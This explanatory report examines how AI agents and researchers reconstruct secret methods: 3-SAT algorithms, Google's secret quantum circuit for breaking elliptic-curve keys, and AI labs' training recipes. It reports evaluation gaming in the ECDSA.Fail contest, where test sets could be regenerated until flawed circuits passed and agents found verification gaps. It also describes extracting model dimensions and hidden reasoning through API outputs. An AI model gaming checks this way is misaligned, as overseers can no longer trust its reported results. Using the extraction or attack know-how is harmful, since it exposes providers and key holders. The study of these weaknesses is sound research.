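Explanations of its failures helped Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often, but it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms with or without them. It succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without explanations, 30.1% when a copy of itself wrote them, and 36.6% when the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Without explanations, its answers grew shorter from round to round and it tended to give up, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". Even with explanations, it could get stuck. In one failed attempt to reinvent Dijkstra's algorithm, it was still submitting the slower Bellman–Ford algorithm in round 20 and suggested that the time limit might be a mistake.

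More rounds didn't help much either. Given 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered no further algorithms after the first round. So a rival that is stuck may do better to start many fresh attempts than to keep correcting one.

### Are these rates too high or too low?

Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because a model that has not fully forgotten an algorithm may be remembering it. For example, after Gemma-4-12B was made to forget Dijkstra's algorithm, about a quarter of its answers to the test questions still revealed knowledge of it, and its success rate without hints was 88.3%, up from 52.3% before. Its success is therefore poor evidence of reinvention.

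The training may also have made some rates too low. The judge withheld the reward from any answer that stated the algorithm's central idea, even as a new derivation. That may have taught models to avoid the idea as well as to forget it. In the failed attempt at Dijkstra's task, Qwen3-4B-Thinking generated the key step, processing points in order of their current distance, but rejected it as belonging to Prim's algorithm. In a few cases, the training also damaged other abilities. After Gemma-4-12B forgot the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which reverses a step used in data compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%.

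Model size matters more for anyone trying to protect a secret today, because a rival can use far stronger models than Gemma-4-12B or Gemma-4-31B. With the names blocked, the 12B model completed the Strassen task in 0.8% of attempts and the 31B model in 43.8%. The larger model may have recalled the algorithm without its name, so inventive ability may not explain the whole difference.

### Frontier models and new algorithms

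In matrix multiplication, the strongest models have gone far beyond Strassen's algorithm. According to computer scientist Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to about 2.371 in August 2026. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and later proved it optimal. Nobody had published a method with that exponent, so OpenAI's model could not have remembered one.

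New results also avoid the problem of forgetting, but they are a biased sample because companies announce successes. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, but its model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, Lance Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

Many of these problems also had useful published work around them. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of the theorems, which concerns games whose players share quantum states. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper left off and then gets past the limits of his approach. His paper was a large hint, but only enough for a stronger model than GPT-5.5, which hadn't made much progress when he gave it the same problem a month earlier.

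The 3-SAT problem is a harder test because there was no public sign that the algorithm existed. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", and solving it means determining whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all. Trying every combination for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers had used this assumption since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard.

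On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶. With the paper's actual settings, the algorithm is plain exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. This algorithm would have had no commercial value as a secret, but how the two laboratories found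 their versions is relevant to secrets that do.

### Did the two laboratories work independently?

Anthropic posted its own refutation on 27 October. According to the provenance statement in its paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The statement describes OpenAI's result as independent and concurrent, so Anthropic knew about that result when it published.

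If the date is right, Anthropic had the main idea ten days before OpenAI's announcement and can't have taken it from there. OpenAI's preprint, which Fortnow links to, is dated 25 October, two days before Anthropic's paper appeared, so OpenAI can't have copied that paper. Fortnow reports that Anthropic's paper came later, but doesn't discuss what either company knew about the other's work.

Independent discovery is therefore the most likely explanation, though this depends partly on Anthropic's own account of when its model found the algorithm. The publication dates also don't rule out that someone at one company heard privately about the other's work. Similar suspicions arose before OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to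 Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The two models could still draw on the same public research. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including a 2024 result by Björklund and Kaski that connects the difficulty of a search problem to the theory behind fast matrix multiplication. It isn't surprising that two laboratories with similar models, the same literature and the same famous problem succeeded at nearly the same time. Gasarch reports that both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question.

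### How much of the answer is missing?

If Anthropic had decided on 16 October to keep its algorithm secret, the secret would have lasted ten days. Most companies' secrets are safer, because rivals may not know that the problem exists or may have no easy way to test an answer. 3-SAT, by contrast, is a famous problem with an exact definition, and both companies could have a computer check their proofs in the language Lean.

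How long a secret lasts depends mainly on how much of it a rival's model would still have to find. Even revealing that a method exists gives rivals a hint. Google took that risk when it announced a quantum circuit but kept the design secret. Publishing the whole method ends the protection. Fortnow notes that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof within two days of OpenAI's announcement.

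A company could test whether a model can reinvent its secret algorithm by running Zhao and colleagues' experiment on it. If the method was never in the training data, the company wouldn't need to make the model forget it first. It could give the model the problem alone, then add one sentence of explanation, then a paragraph, and see how much help the model needs. If one sentence is enough, the company has to protect that sentence as carefully as its source code. To keep the secret from reaching a model provider during the test, it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

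The company would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out, because forecasts of what models can't do have turned out wrong. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that models now find the proofs themselves. He still believes that settling P versus NP will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own, but he no longer predicts what it will prove next.

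## What happened when Google kept a quantum circuit secret?

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI announced a way to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. It published the resources the attack would need and a proof that the method existed, but kept the method secret. An outside researcher matched Google's result two months later. By late July, a public contest in which people worked with AI agents had produced a circuit that needed about half the resources of Google's, by a combined measure.

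### What the circuit does

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. The owner of a Bitcoin wallet has a secret number, k. Adding together k copies of a fixed public point, G, gives the public key, another point called P. Computing P from k is quick because it can be done by repeated doubling. Working back from P to k would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known methods. Anyone who found k could sign payments as the owner.

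Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would find k on a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. Most of its work consists of adding points, and Google's secret circuit performs one such addition. To add the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it computes a slope λ and then the new point (x₃, y₃):

λ = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂), x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂, y₃ = λ(x₂ − x₃) − y₂.

The arithmetic is modular, meaning only the remainder after dividing by a fixed 256-bit prime matters. Division is a small part of the computation on an ordinary computer but most of it on a quantum computer, which can't simply erase its intermediate results and usually has to undo the steps that produced them.

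The resources the circuit needs are measured by its number of logical qubits and its number of Toffoli gates. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), the announcement of 31 March, describes logical qubits as error-corrected qubits, each composed of hundreds of physical ones. The number of logical qubits measures how much working memory the circuit needs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are resource-intensive, and their number largely determines how long the computation takes.

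Google had two circuits, one that used fewer qubits and one that used fewer gates. The one with fewer gates used at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates per addition. A full attack needs 28 additions, and each takes about 0.2 million more gates to look up points in a table. The total is therefore 28 × 2.3 million, or about 64 million gates, which Google announced as fewer than 70 million. The best earlier design with a low gate count, by Litinski, needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

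Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run the attack. If it did the first half of the computation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key appeared. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a block of transactions, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before the network recorded it.

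### A proof in place of the circuit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone has a solution without revealing the solution. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the sum. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

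Google gave the circuit as a private input to a program that simulated it on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, counted the qubits and gates, and published upper limits for both. An ordinary computer could run the program because the circuit uses only quantum operations that are easy to simulate.

The program generated its test inputs from the circuit's own data, so Google couldn't simply choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³¹. The proof doesn't rule out much rarer errors, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate those.

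Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof revealed two facts about the design. The circuit performs point addition with classical reversible logic, and it uses windowed arithmetic, which handles the key in blocks of several bits. They considered both unsurprising because earlier designs had done the same. They also disclosed that the circuits need about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key. They withheld the arrangement of the gates, which is what a rival would need.

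Google also had to publish the program that checked the circuit, because otherwise nobody could have known what the proof established. That program gave outsiders a detailed model for an evaluator that coding agents could use.

### A forged proof

Two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to beat Google's by certifying a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The proof relied on flaws the firm had found in Google's checking program, not on a quantum breakthrough.

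The program accepted the circuit file without checking that it was well formed, to save computation. Trail of Bits inserted invalid operation codes that made the simulator carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. Another flaw let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, which reset the qubit to zero. The circuit could then skip the difficult task of undoing earlier steps, which a real quantum circuit would have to do.

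Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected. The forgery showed that a valid proof from the original program was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody could tell a forged proof from one based on a better circuit. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the software that checks the secret.

Trail of Bits also used published research to work out which problem Google must have solved. Division had used the most resources in earlier circuits, and one standard method needed about 512 extra qubits to keep it reversible. Google's totals were too low to include them. The firm couldn't say how Google had avoided needing these qubits, but it had identified division as the part of the circuit outsiders should focus on.

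### How Schrottenloher matched the circuit

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published a complete design that needs similar resources to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). Craig Gidney, who had found Google's method, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he says Google's team had already published the key technique in a paper about Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a different quantum algorithm that also depends on efficient multiplication. The team knew that anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together", which Gidney says Schrottenloher did.

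The technique separates division into a recording stage and a replay stage. A small example is dividing by 5 when only remainders after division by 13 count. The circuit starts with the pair (13, 5) and repeats a simple procedure. If the second number is even, it halves it. If the second number is odd, it swaps the two numbers if the first is larger, subtracts the first from the second, and halves the result. It records what it did at each step, then applies the same operations to another pair, which starts at (0, 1):

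| Recorded operations | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (13, 5) | (0, 1) |
| Swap, subtract, halve | (5, 4) | (1, 6) |
| Halve | (5, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Halve | (5, 1) | (1, 8) |
| Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 2) | (8, 3) |
| Halve | (1, 1) | (8, 8) |
| Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (8, 0) |

In the second pair, the circuit adds 13 to a negative number to make it positive, and to an odd number before halving it. The replay ends with 8, which serves as one-fifth because 5 × 8 = 40, and 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. If the second pair starts at (0, 3) instead, the replay ends with 3 ÷ 5 without a separate multiplication.

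Earlier circuits kept both pairs in memory at once. With record and replay, the first pair shrinks while the record grows, and the second pair is needed only later. Schrottenloher calculates that the record takes about 2.12 qubits per bit of the key and the second pair takes two more. This gives a minimum of about 4.12 qubits per bit, close to the 4.5 Google had announced.

He also made his own improvements to the modular arithmetic. One was to compare only the leading bits of two numbers, which saves gates but occasionally gives a wrong answer. Another was to use the fact that Bitcoin's prime is only slightly below 2²⁵⁶, which makes remainders easier to compute. Gidney says the details of the two designs differ but the key ideas are the same. A commercial rival wouldn't normally get that confirmation from the secret's owner.

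| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, saving gates | 1,425 | 2^21.00 (2.10 million) |
| Schrottenloher, saving gates | 1,446 | 2^20.83 (1.86 million) |
| Google, saving qubits | 1,175 | 2^21.36 (2.69 million) |
| Schrottenloher, saving qubits | 1,192 | 2^21.19 (2.39 million) |

His gate-saving circuit needs 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 11% fewer gates. He published the code, so other researchers could check and reuse the design.

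Some outsiders had expected a reconstruction, but not this quickly. In April, Ben Goertzel, who leads the AI project SingularityNET, predicted in *Google’s Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot* that three to five experts could get within two to three times Google's gate counts in six to twelve months. He based this on how much of the design Google had disclosed, including the number of additions and the size of the windows. His reasoning was sound, but one researcher got a better result in a third of the shortest time he predicted. In the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Tiepelt (2026) had already called Google's figures "not so surprising" on 2 April and suggested that they came from optimisations similar to those in a published paper on breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem.

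Schrottenloher was unusually well prepared, however. He had co-written the paper with the lowest published qubit count for this attack (Ivezic, 2026, *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*). An ordinary team would probably have taken longer than two months.

### What AI agents added

While Schrottenloher was finishing his paper, Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, was trying to rebuild the circuit with AI agents. Sreeram Kannan, founder of EigenCloud, claimed that two students on his team had reproduced about 80% of Google's result in a weekend, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. Gautham Anant, an undergraduate, made existing circuits about twice as good, and Gajesh Naik, then 18, improved them further with a group of agents.

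This claim is hard to assess because Coinlive's account is second-hand and leaves the 80% undefined. The figure could mean 80% of the improvement over earlier circuits, or a circuit 80% as efficient as Google's. At about the same time, Eigen Labs opened a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, in which lower scores are better. Its starting circuit scored 3.6 times as high as Google's. Either the contest didn't start from the students' best circuit, or that circuit was far from matching Google's on this measure.

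The contest left much better evidence. It began on 30 May, and by 26 July more than 100 participants had used agents to produce over 400 accepted improvements. An evaluator modelled on Google's tested each circuit on 9,024 inputs, and the score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report these results:

| Circuit | Qubits × gates | Score |
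|---|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 2,715 × 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Google, saving gates | 1,425 × 2,100,000 | 2.993 billion |
| Best on 26 July | 1,151 × 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |
| Later improvement | 1,321 × 952,707 | 1.259 billion |

The best score on 26 July was 86% below the starting score and half of Google's. The later circuit used more qubits but few enough gates that the product of the two fell further. The company WarpSpeed has since claimed a circuit 2.5 times as efficient as Google's, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. WarpSpeed also says its agents found gaps in the contest's verification, the same kind of weakness Trail of Bits had exploited in Google's program.

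Long and colleagues warn against reading the table as a strict ranking, because the contest's task was easier than Google's. The contest circuits add a point supplied by an ordinary computer, whereas Google's adds one it selects from a table using quantum data. When Long and colleagues adapted the best July circuit to select points this way, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 gates, for a score of 1.957 billion. That is about a third below Google's score, rather than half. Google's figures are also upper limits, so its actual circuit may be somewhat better.

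The tests also used a finite set of inputs, which participants could change. Adding operations that cancel each other out leaves a circuit's function unchanged but produces a new set of test inputs, so a participant could keep trying until an imperfect circuit passed. The best July circuit passed all 9,024 official tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. At that rate, only about one test set in 34 million would contain no failures. A companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), describes a repaired circuit that had no detected failures on another 100,000 inputs. It selects points from a table and uses 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million gates, both still below Google's limits.

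### Did the agents find the secret?

The agents didn't find the central idea, record and replay, on their own. The paper that introduced it was public when the contest began, but no participant submitted a circuit based on it until Schrottenloher showed how to apply it to elliptic curves. Before switching to it, participants reduced the starting circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002 by packing its memory more tightly and keeping values for less time. The switch reduced the count to 1,168.

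This is only weak evidence that agents couldn't have made the connection. The contest had been open for just a few days when Schrottenloher's paper appeared. It had few participants and no elaborate tools for searching the literature. Long and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked the ability or nobody had directed them to look in the right place.

Once the connection was public, agents implemented and refined it quickly. This fits Zhao and colleagues' forgetting experiments, where models did far better with a procedure to follow. But the agents also went beyond the published design. Jump-2, for example, combines consecutive steps of the recording stage and compresses the resulting record. A later method called ping-pong changes the two numbers in turn on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't need to compare and swap them. The contest's records don't show how much of each idea came from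 a person and how much from a model.

People usually chose the direction, supplied specialist knowledge and decided when a search had stalled. Agents proposed changes, wrote code, ran tests and diagnosed failures. Some participants had one agent coordinate several others, each testing one hypothesis. Others used agents to study competing submissions and identify which changes had helped. One participant trained a smaller model on examples of good circuits, but its performance stopped improving, even with a larger model and further training. Long and colleagues suspect that tools and feedback from the evaluator mattered more than task-specific training.

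It's unclear how far one company could have got alone. Contest participants could build on one another's published code, and several long stalls ended when someone else brought a different approach. A company working in secret would have to come up with that variety of approaches itself. Many participants' failed attempts remained private, so the total effort is unknown. The companion paper concludes that the record doesn't separate any advantage of using agents from other factors.

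### Gidney's case against this kind of secrecy

Gidney had wanted to try a zero-knowledge proof but didn't expect the secret to last the year, partly because of the earlier paper. Circuits for different purposes share components such as adders and multipliers, so a team that wants to hide an improvement in one circuit may have to stop publishing about others. He also gives three reasons why such secrets would fail even without the mistake of publishing related work.

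Trying to hide something can draw attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He describes the point-addition contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper.

Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. An announcement can change what people work on, too. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 10% chance that a threefold saving is possible, and a 50% chance that it would find the saving if so. Its chance of success is then 5%, so it may well choose another project. A proof that the saving exists raises that chance to 50%, even if the proof doesn't reveal the method.

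The dates fit this explanation. Gidney found the improvement about ten months before Google announced it, and the paper containing the key technique had been public since autumn 2025. Nobody outside Google published the connection during those months, but Schrottenloher did so within two months of the announcement. But other researchers were already working on the problem. Luo and colleagues posted a compact method for modular division days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response to it. Somebody might therefore have found Google's method anyway, but the announcement probably led to its discovery sooner.

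Gidney's last reason is the risk of what cryptographers call rubber-hose cryptanalysis, which means beating someone until they reveal a secret. Publishing a zero-knowledge proof reveals who knows the method. If a quantum computer capable of the attack already existed, he writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that only you could carry out the attack with far fewer computing resources. Companies face a milder version of this problem, since rivals can learn from an announcement whose employees to recruit.

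He concludes on his own blog that the benefits of Google's approach were negligible and that researchers should "just publish openly". Google may not share his view.

### Why Google withheld the circuit

Google originally justified the secrecy on safety grounds, not commercial ones. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell its developer first and publish the details after users have had time to install a fix. Babbush and colleagues argue that the details of a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography should be withheld for longer, because replacing the cryptography is slow. The substitutes need more resources to run, and a cryptocurrency's users have to agree on the change. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old type of wallet that exposes its public key, and an upgrade can't protect coins whose owners have lost their private keys.

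Saying nothing would also have been risky, because people who overestimated the resources needed for an attack might put off replacing the cryptography. But an alarming estimate published without evidence could damage confidence in a currency whether or not it was true. Babbush and colleagues therefore wanted to publish an estimate that people could trust without giving attackers the circuit. Babbush and Neven report that Google discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urge other research teams to adopt the same approach.

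Withholding the circuit kept its details from the public for only two months. The delay had little practical effect because no existing quantum computer could have run the circuit. Google's own deadline for replacing vulnerable cryptography is 2029. A delay would have to last for years to help much, and the case for one would be stronger if a capable machine were close. Trail of Bits argues that even then, a zero-knowledge proof can't replace eventual publication, because defenders rely on technical details and other researchers need them to improve on the work.

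### How typical was this secret?

Rebuilding the circuit was easier because the key technique was in a public paper and Google had told everyone that a better circuit existed. A company that wants to profit from a secret method can often avoid both disclosures. Before relying on secrecy, it could check whether its researchers' papers, including those about other applications, already reveal the method. Rivals' AI agents may not keep missing such connections, since Long and colleagues want to improve agents' ability to search distant literature.

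Google also published the exact resources its circuit needed, so outsiders could tell when they had matched its result. A company can keep such figures private, but customers and investors may then have less reason to believe its claims.

An easy way to test circuits probably helped the agents most. An ordinary computer could check each circuit automatically, so participants could fail many times. The public record contains 826 submissions up to 26 July, 414 of which the contest rejected or couldn't process. If each of the 826 had needed a week-long experiment, testing them one after another would have taken almost 16 years. Long and colleagues consider their approach less suitable when tests are unreliable or too expensive to repeat.

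## Can outsiders reconstruct how an AI lab trains its models?

Outsiders can work out some facts about how an AI company trained a model, but rarely the whole method. Coding agents can already find better ways to train small models and describe them in a few words. They help a rival less with ideas that only a large training run can test, because each run needs so much computing power.

### What papers, prices and outputs reveal

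AI companies publish reports on their models, but these often cover test results in much more detail than training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also see how many layers the network has, how wide they are and what vocabulary it uses. The download doesn't normally include the training data or a record of failed experiments.

Outsiders can roughly estimate the size of a model offered only as an online service from its price and speed, because larger models need more computation. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) cites an outside estimate of 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Such estimates are uncertain because price also depends on the company's chips and profit margin, and speed depends on techniques such as speculative decoding. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be much larger than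 its speed suggests.

Outsiders can sometimes work out exact details of a model's design from its outputs. At each step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An outsider with enough complete sets of scores could count those ways and learn the length of the list, which is called the model's width. In 2024 researchers used this method to find the widths of several OpenAI models, and OpenAI and Google then changed what their services return. The width doesn't reveal the number of layers or anything about the training method.

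Outsiders can also study the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Some companies publish theirs, and customers can often see how many tokens a piece of text uses because companies charge by the token. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair of symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects which pairs were common in that sample. Researchers used GPT-4o's tokenizer to estimate that about 39% of its sample was not in English. OpenAI may have trained the model itself on a different mixture of text.

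If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. This identifies one document, but doesn't show how the company filtered its data or how much weight it gave each source. Users have also sometimes extracted parts of models' hidden reasoning or text from internal documents.

Companies treat much of the remaining information as sensitive. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

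### Copying the behaviour without the recipe

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it behaves similarly. For example, a company that wants a model to answer tax questions could send 100,000 of them to a leading model and train a smaller model on the answers it gets back.

The smaller model would learn what good answers look like, but the answers wouldn't show its owner how the leading laboratory produced a model that could give them. They also wouldn't show how to train a model more cheaply, just as a program's output doesn't show how many servers it needs.

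A company needs the laboratory's training method, or an equally good one, to train large models as cheaply as the laboratory does or to build a better model than the one it copied. It doesn't need the method if it only wants to sell a tax assistant. Distillation can still give a company that wants a better model a head start, because it can improve the copy with its own reinforcement learning, though developers commonly prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models.

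### Rebuilding a method from a description

A rival that obtained a written description of a secret method would still have to turn it into working code. Tests in which AI agents try to reproduce published research give some idea of how hard this is.

*PaperBench* (2025), an early example, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and grades them against detailed rubrics that the papers' authors helped write. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of hints. It uses a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

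Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives the agent the code for one record and asks it to match the next. The agent may get no hint, or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary language, and a short paper. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

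If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes would score 50%.

Without hints, all the agents recovered less than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and at best 46% with all three hints. With only a plain-language description, it recovered 16–26%, depending on how it searched.

Mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. A company's training system may contain dozens of improvements that depend on one another, so a rival with a weak agent could get stuck early even with a good description of each one.

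Agents have improved since then, but a harder test from September 2026 still produced low scores. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each:

| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
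| Code and data | Train the model as well | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

These rates probably understate what a well-funded rival could do, because the test didn't include the strongest closed models. The best agent overall was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. Human researchers don't always succeed either. In an earlier effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, which covered different papers, they reproduced 162 of 255 without using the original code.

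The agents rarely ran out of computing power, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. In the group with the largest budgets, 96 hours on an H100 chip, agents used 6.2% of the time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A thief who took the description of a method would therefore gain more by also taking the results of intermediate experiments.

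Papers also leave out many details that anyone replicating the work has to figure out. Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to work out such details by directing GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Each task was to recreate one figure from a paper within an hour, using a seventh of an H200 chip. In a field that Faraday hadn't trained on, it outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks, according to an AI judge whose rankings the team had compared with those of human experts. The average improvement was only 6–8%. Still, the result suggests that a rival could get more out of an existing coding agent by training another model to supervise it.

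### Which parts of AI research can agents do?

The strongest models look more capable in METR's own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates each task by how long people take to finish it. In its original tests, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR added much longer tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

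Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Rivals can also have people work with AI instead of leaving the work to agents alone. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The experiment covered only one task, and a faster program is easy to recognise.

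AI agents are good at coding and tuning but still poor at choosing which research direction to pursue, which takes judgement and is harder to check. If a leak revealed which direction had worked, a rival could skip that choice and leave the coding and tuning to its agents.

### Automatic searches for better training methods

A rival can also search for its own training method instead of reconstructing the lab's. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple system for doing this. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

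Karpathy then applied all 20 improvements to a larger model that was still small by commercial standards. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. People had already spent months tuning the code, but they had overlooked one component of the network when applying regularisation, a standard way of keeping a network's numbers from growing too large. One of the 20 improvements fixed this.

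*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) builds on Karpathy's set-up and has agents try to improve nine kinds of efficiency, one at a time. Each search starts from the same program and allows 100 experiments of up to ten minutes' training each. A search with Claude Opus 5 cut the training time from 600 seconds to 210, and another search cut the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 13.2 million. Some of these gains came from allowing slightly lower quality than the original program achieved.

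To test whether the discoveries were useful beyond such short runs, Chen and colleagues used them in a new search for quality, then trained the resulting model for an hour. It made better predictions than a reference model of about the same size, even when both used the same amount of computation. This training run was still tiny compared with a commercial one.

Several of the agents' discoveries resembled recent published research. While trying to save parameters, agents arrived at a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times instead of using separate layers for each step. They then added an adjustable scaling factor for each pass, similar to one in a 2026 paper. The models may have been trained on related papers, so this isn't clear evidence that they invented the ideas independently. But a lab's rivals have read the same papers, and their agents may arrive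 at ideas that the lab is keeping secret.

Different searches can also find different ways to train a good model. *AlphaLab* (2026) had several models search for the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second, ahead of GPT-5.2, with a combination of techniques that neither of the others found. So, as with the route planner, a rival could match a lab's performance with a different training recipe.

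These searches work best when there is one clear score to improve. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tested agents on post-training, the training that follows a model's main training, found in March that the agents could beat human engineers on narrow tasks with clear measures of success. The agents didn't match expert teams at broad post-training, which has to improve a model at many things at once.

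### How short can a damaging leak be?

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) measured how much one agent had to tell another to pass on a good training method. They were studying why researchers who reuse the same test data for years don't mislead themselves more often, but their experiment also gives an estimate of how short a leak of such a method could be.

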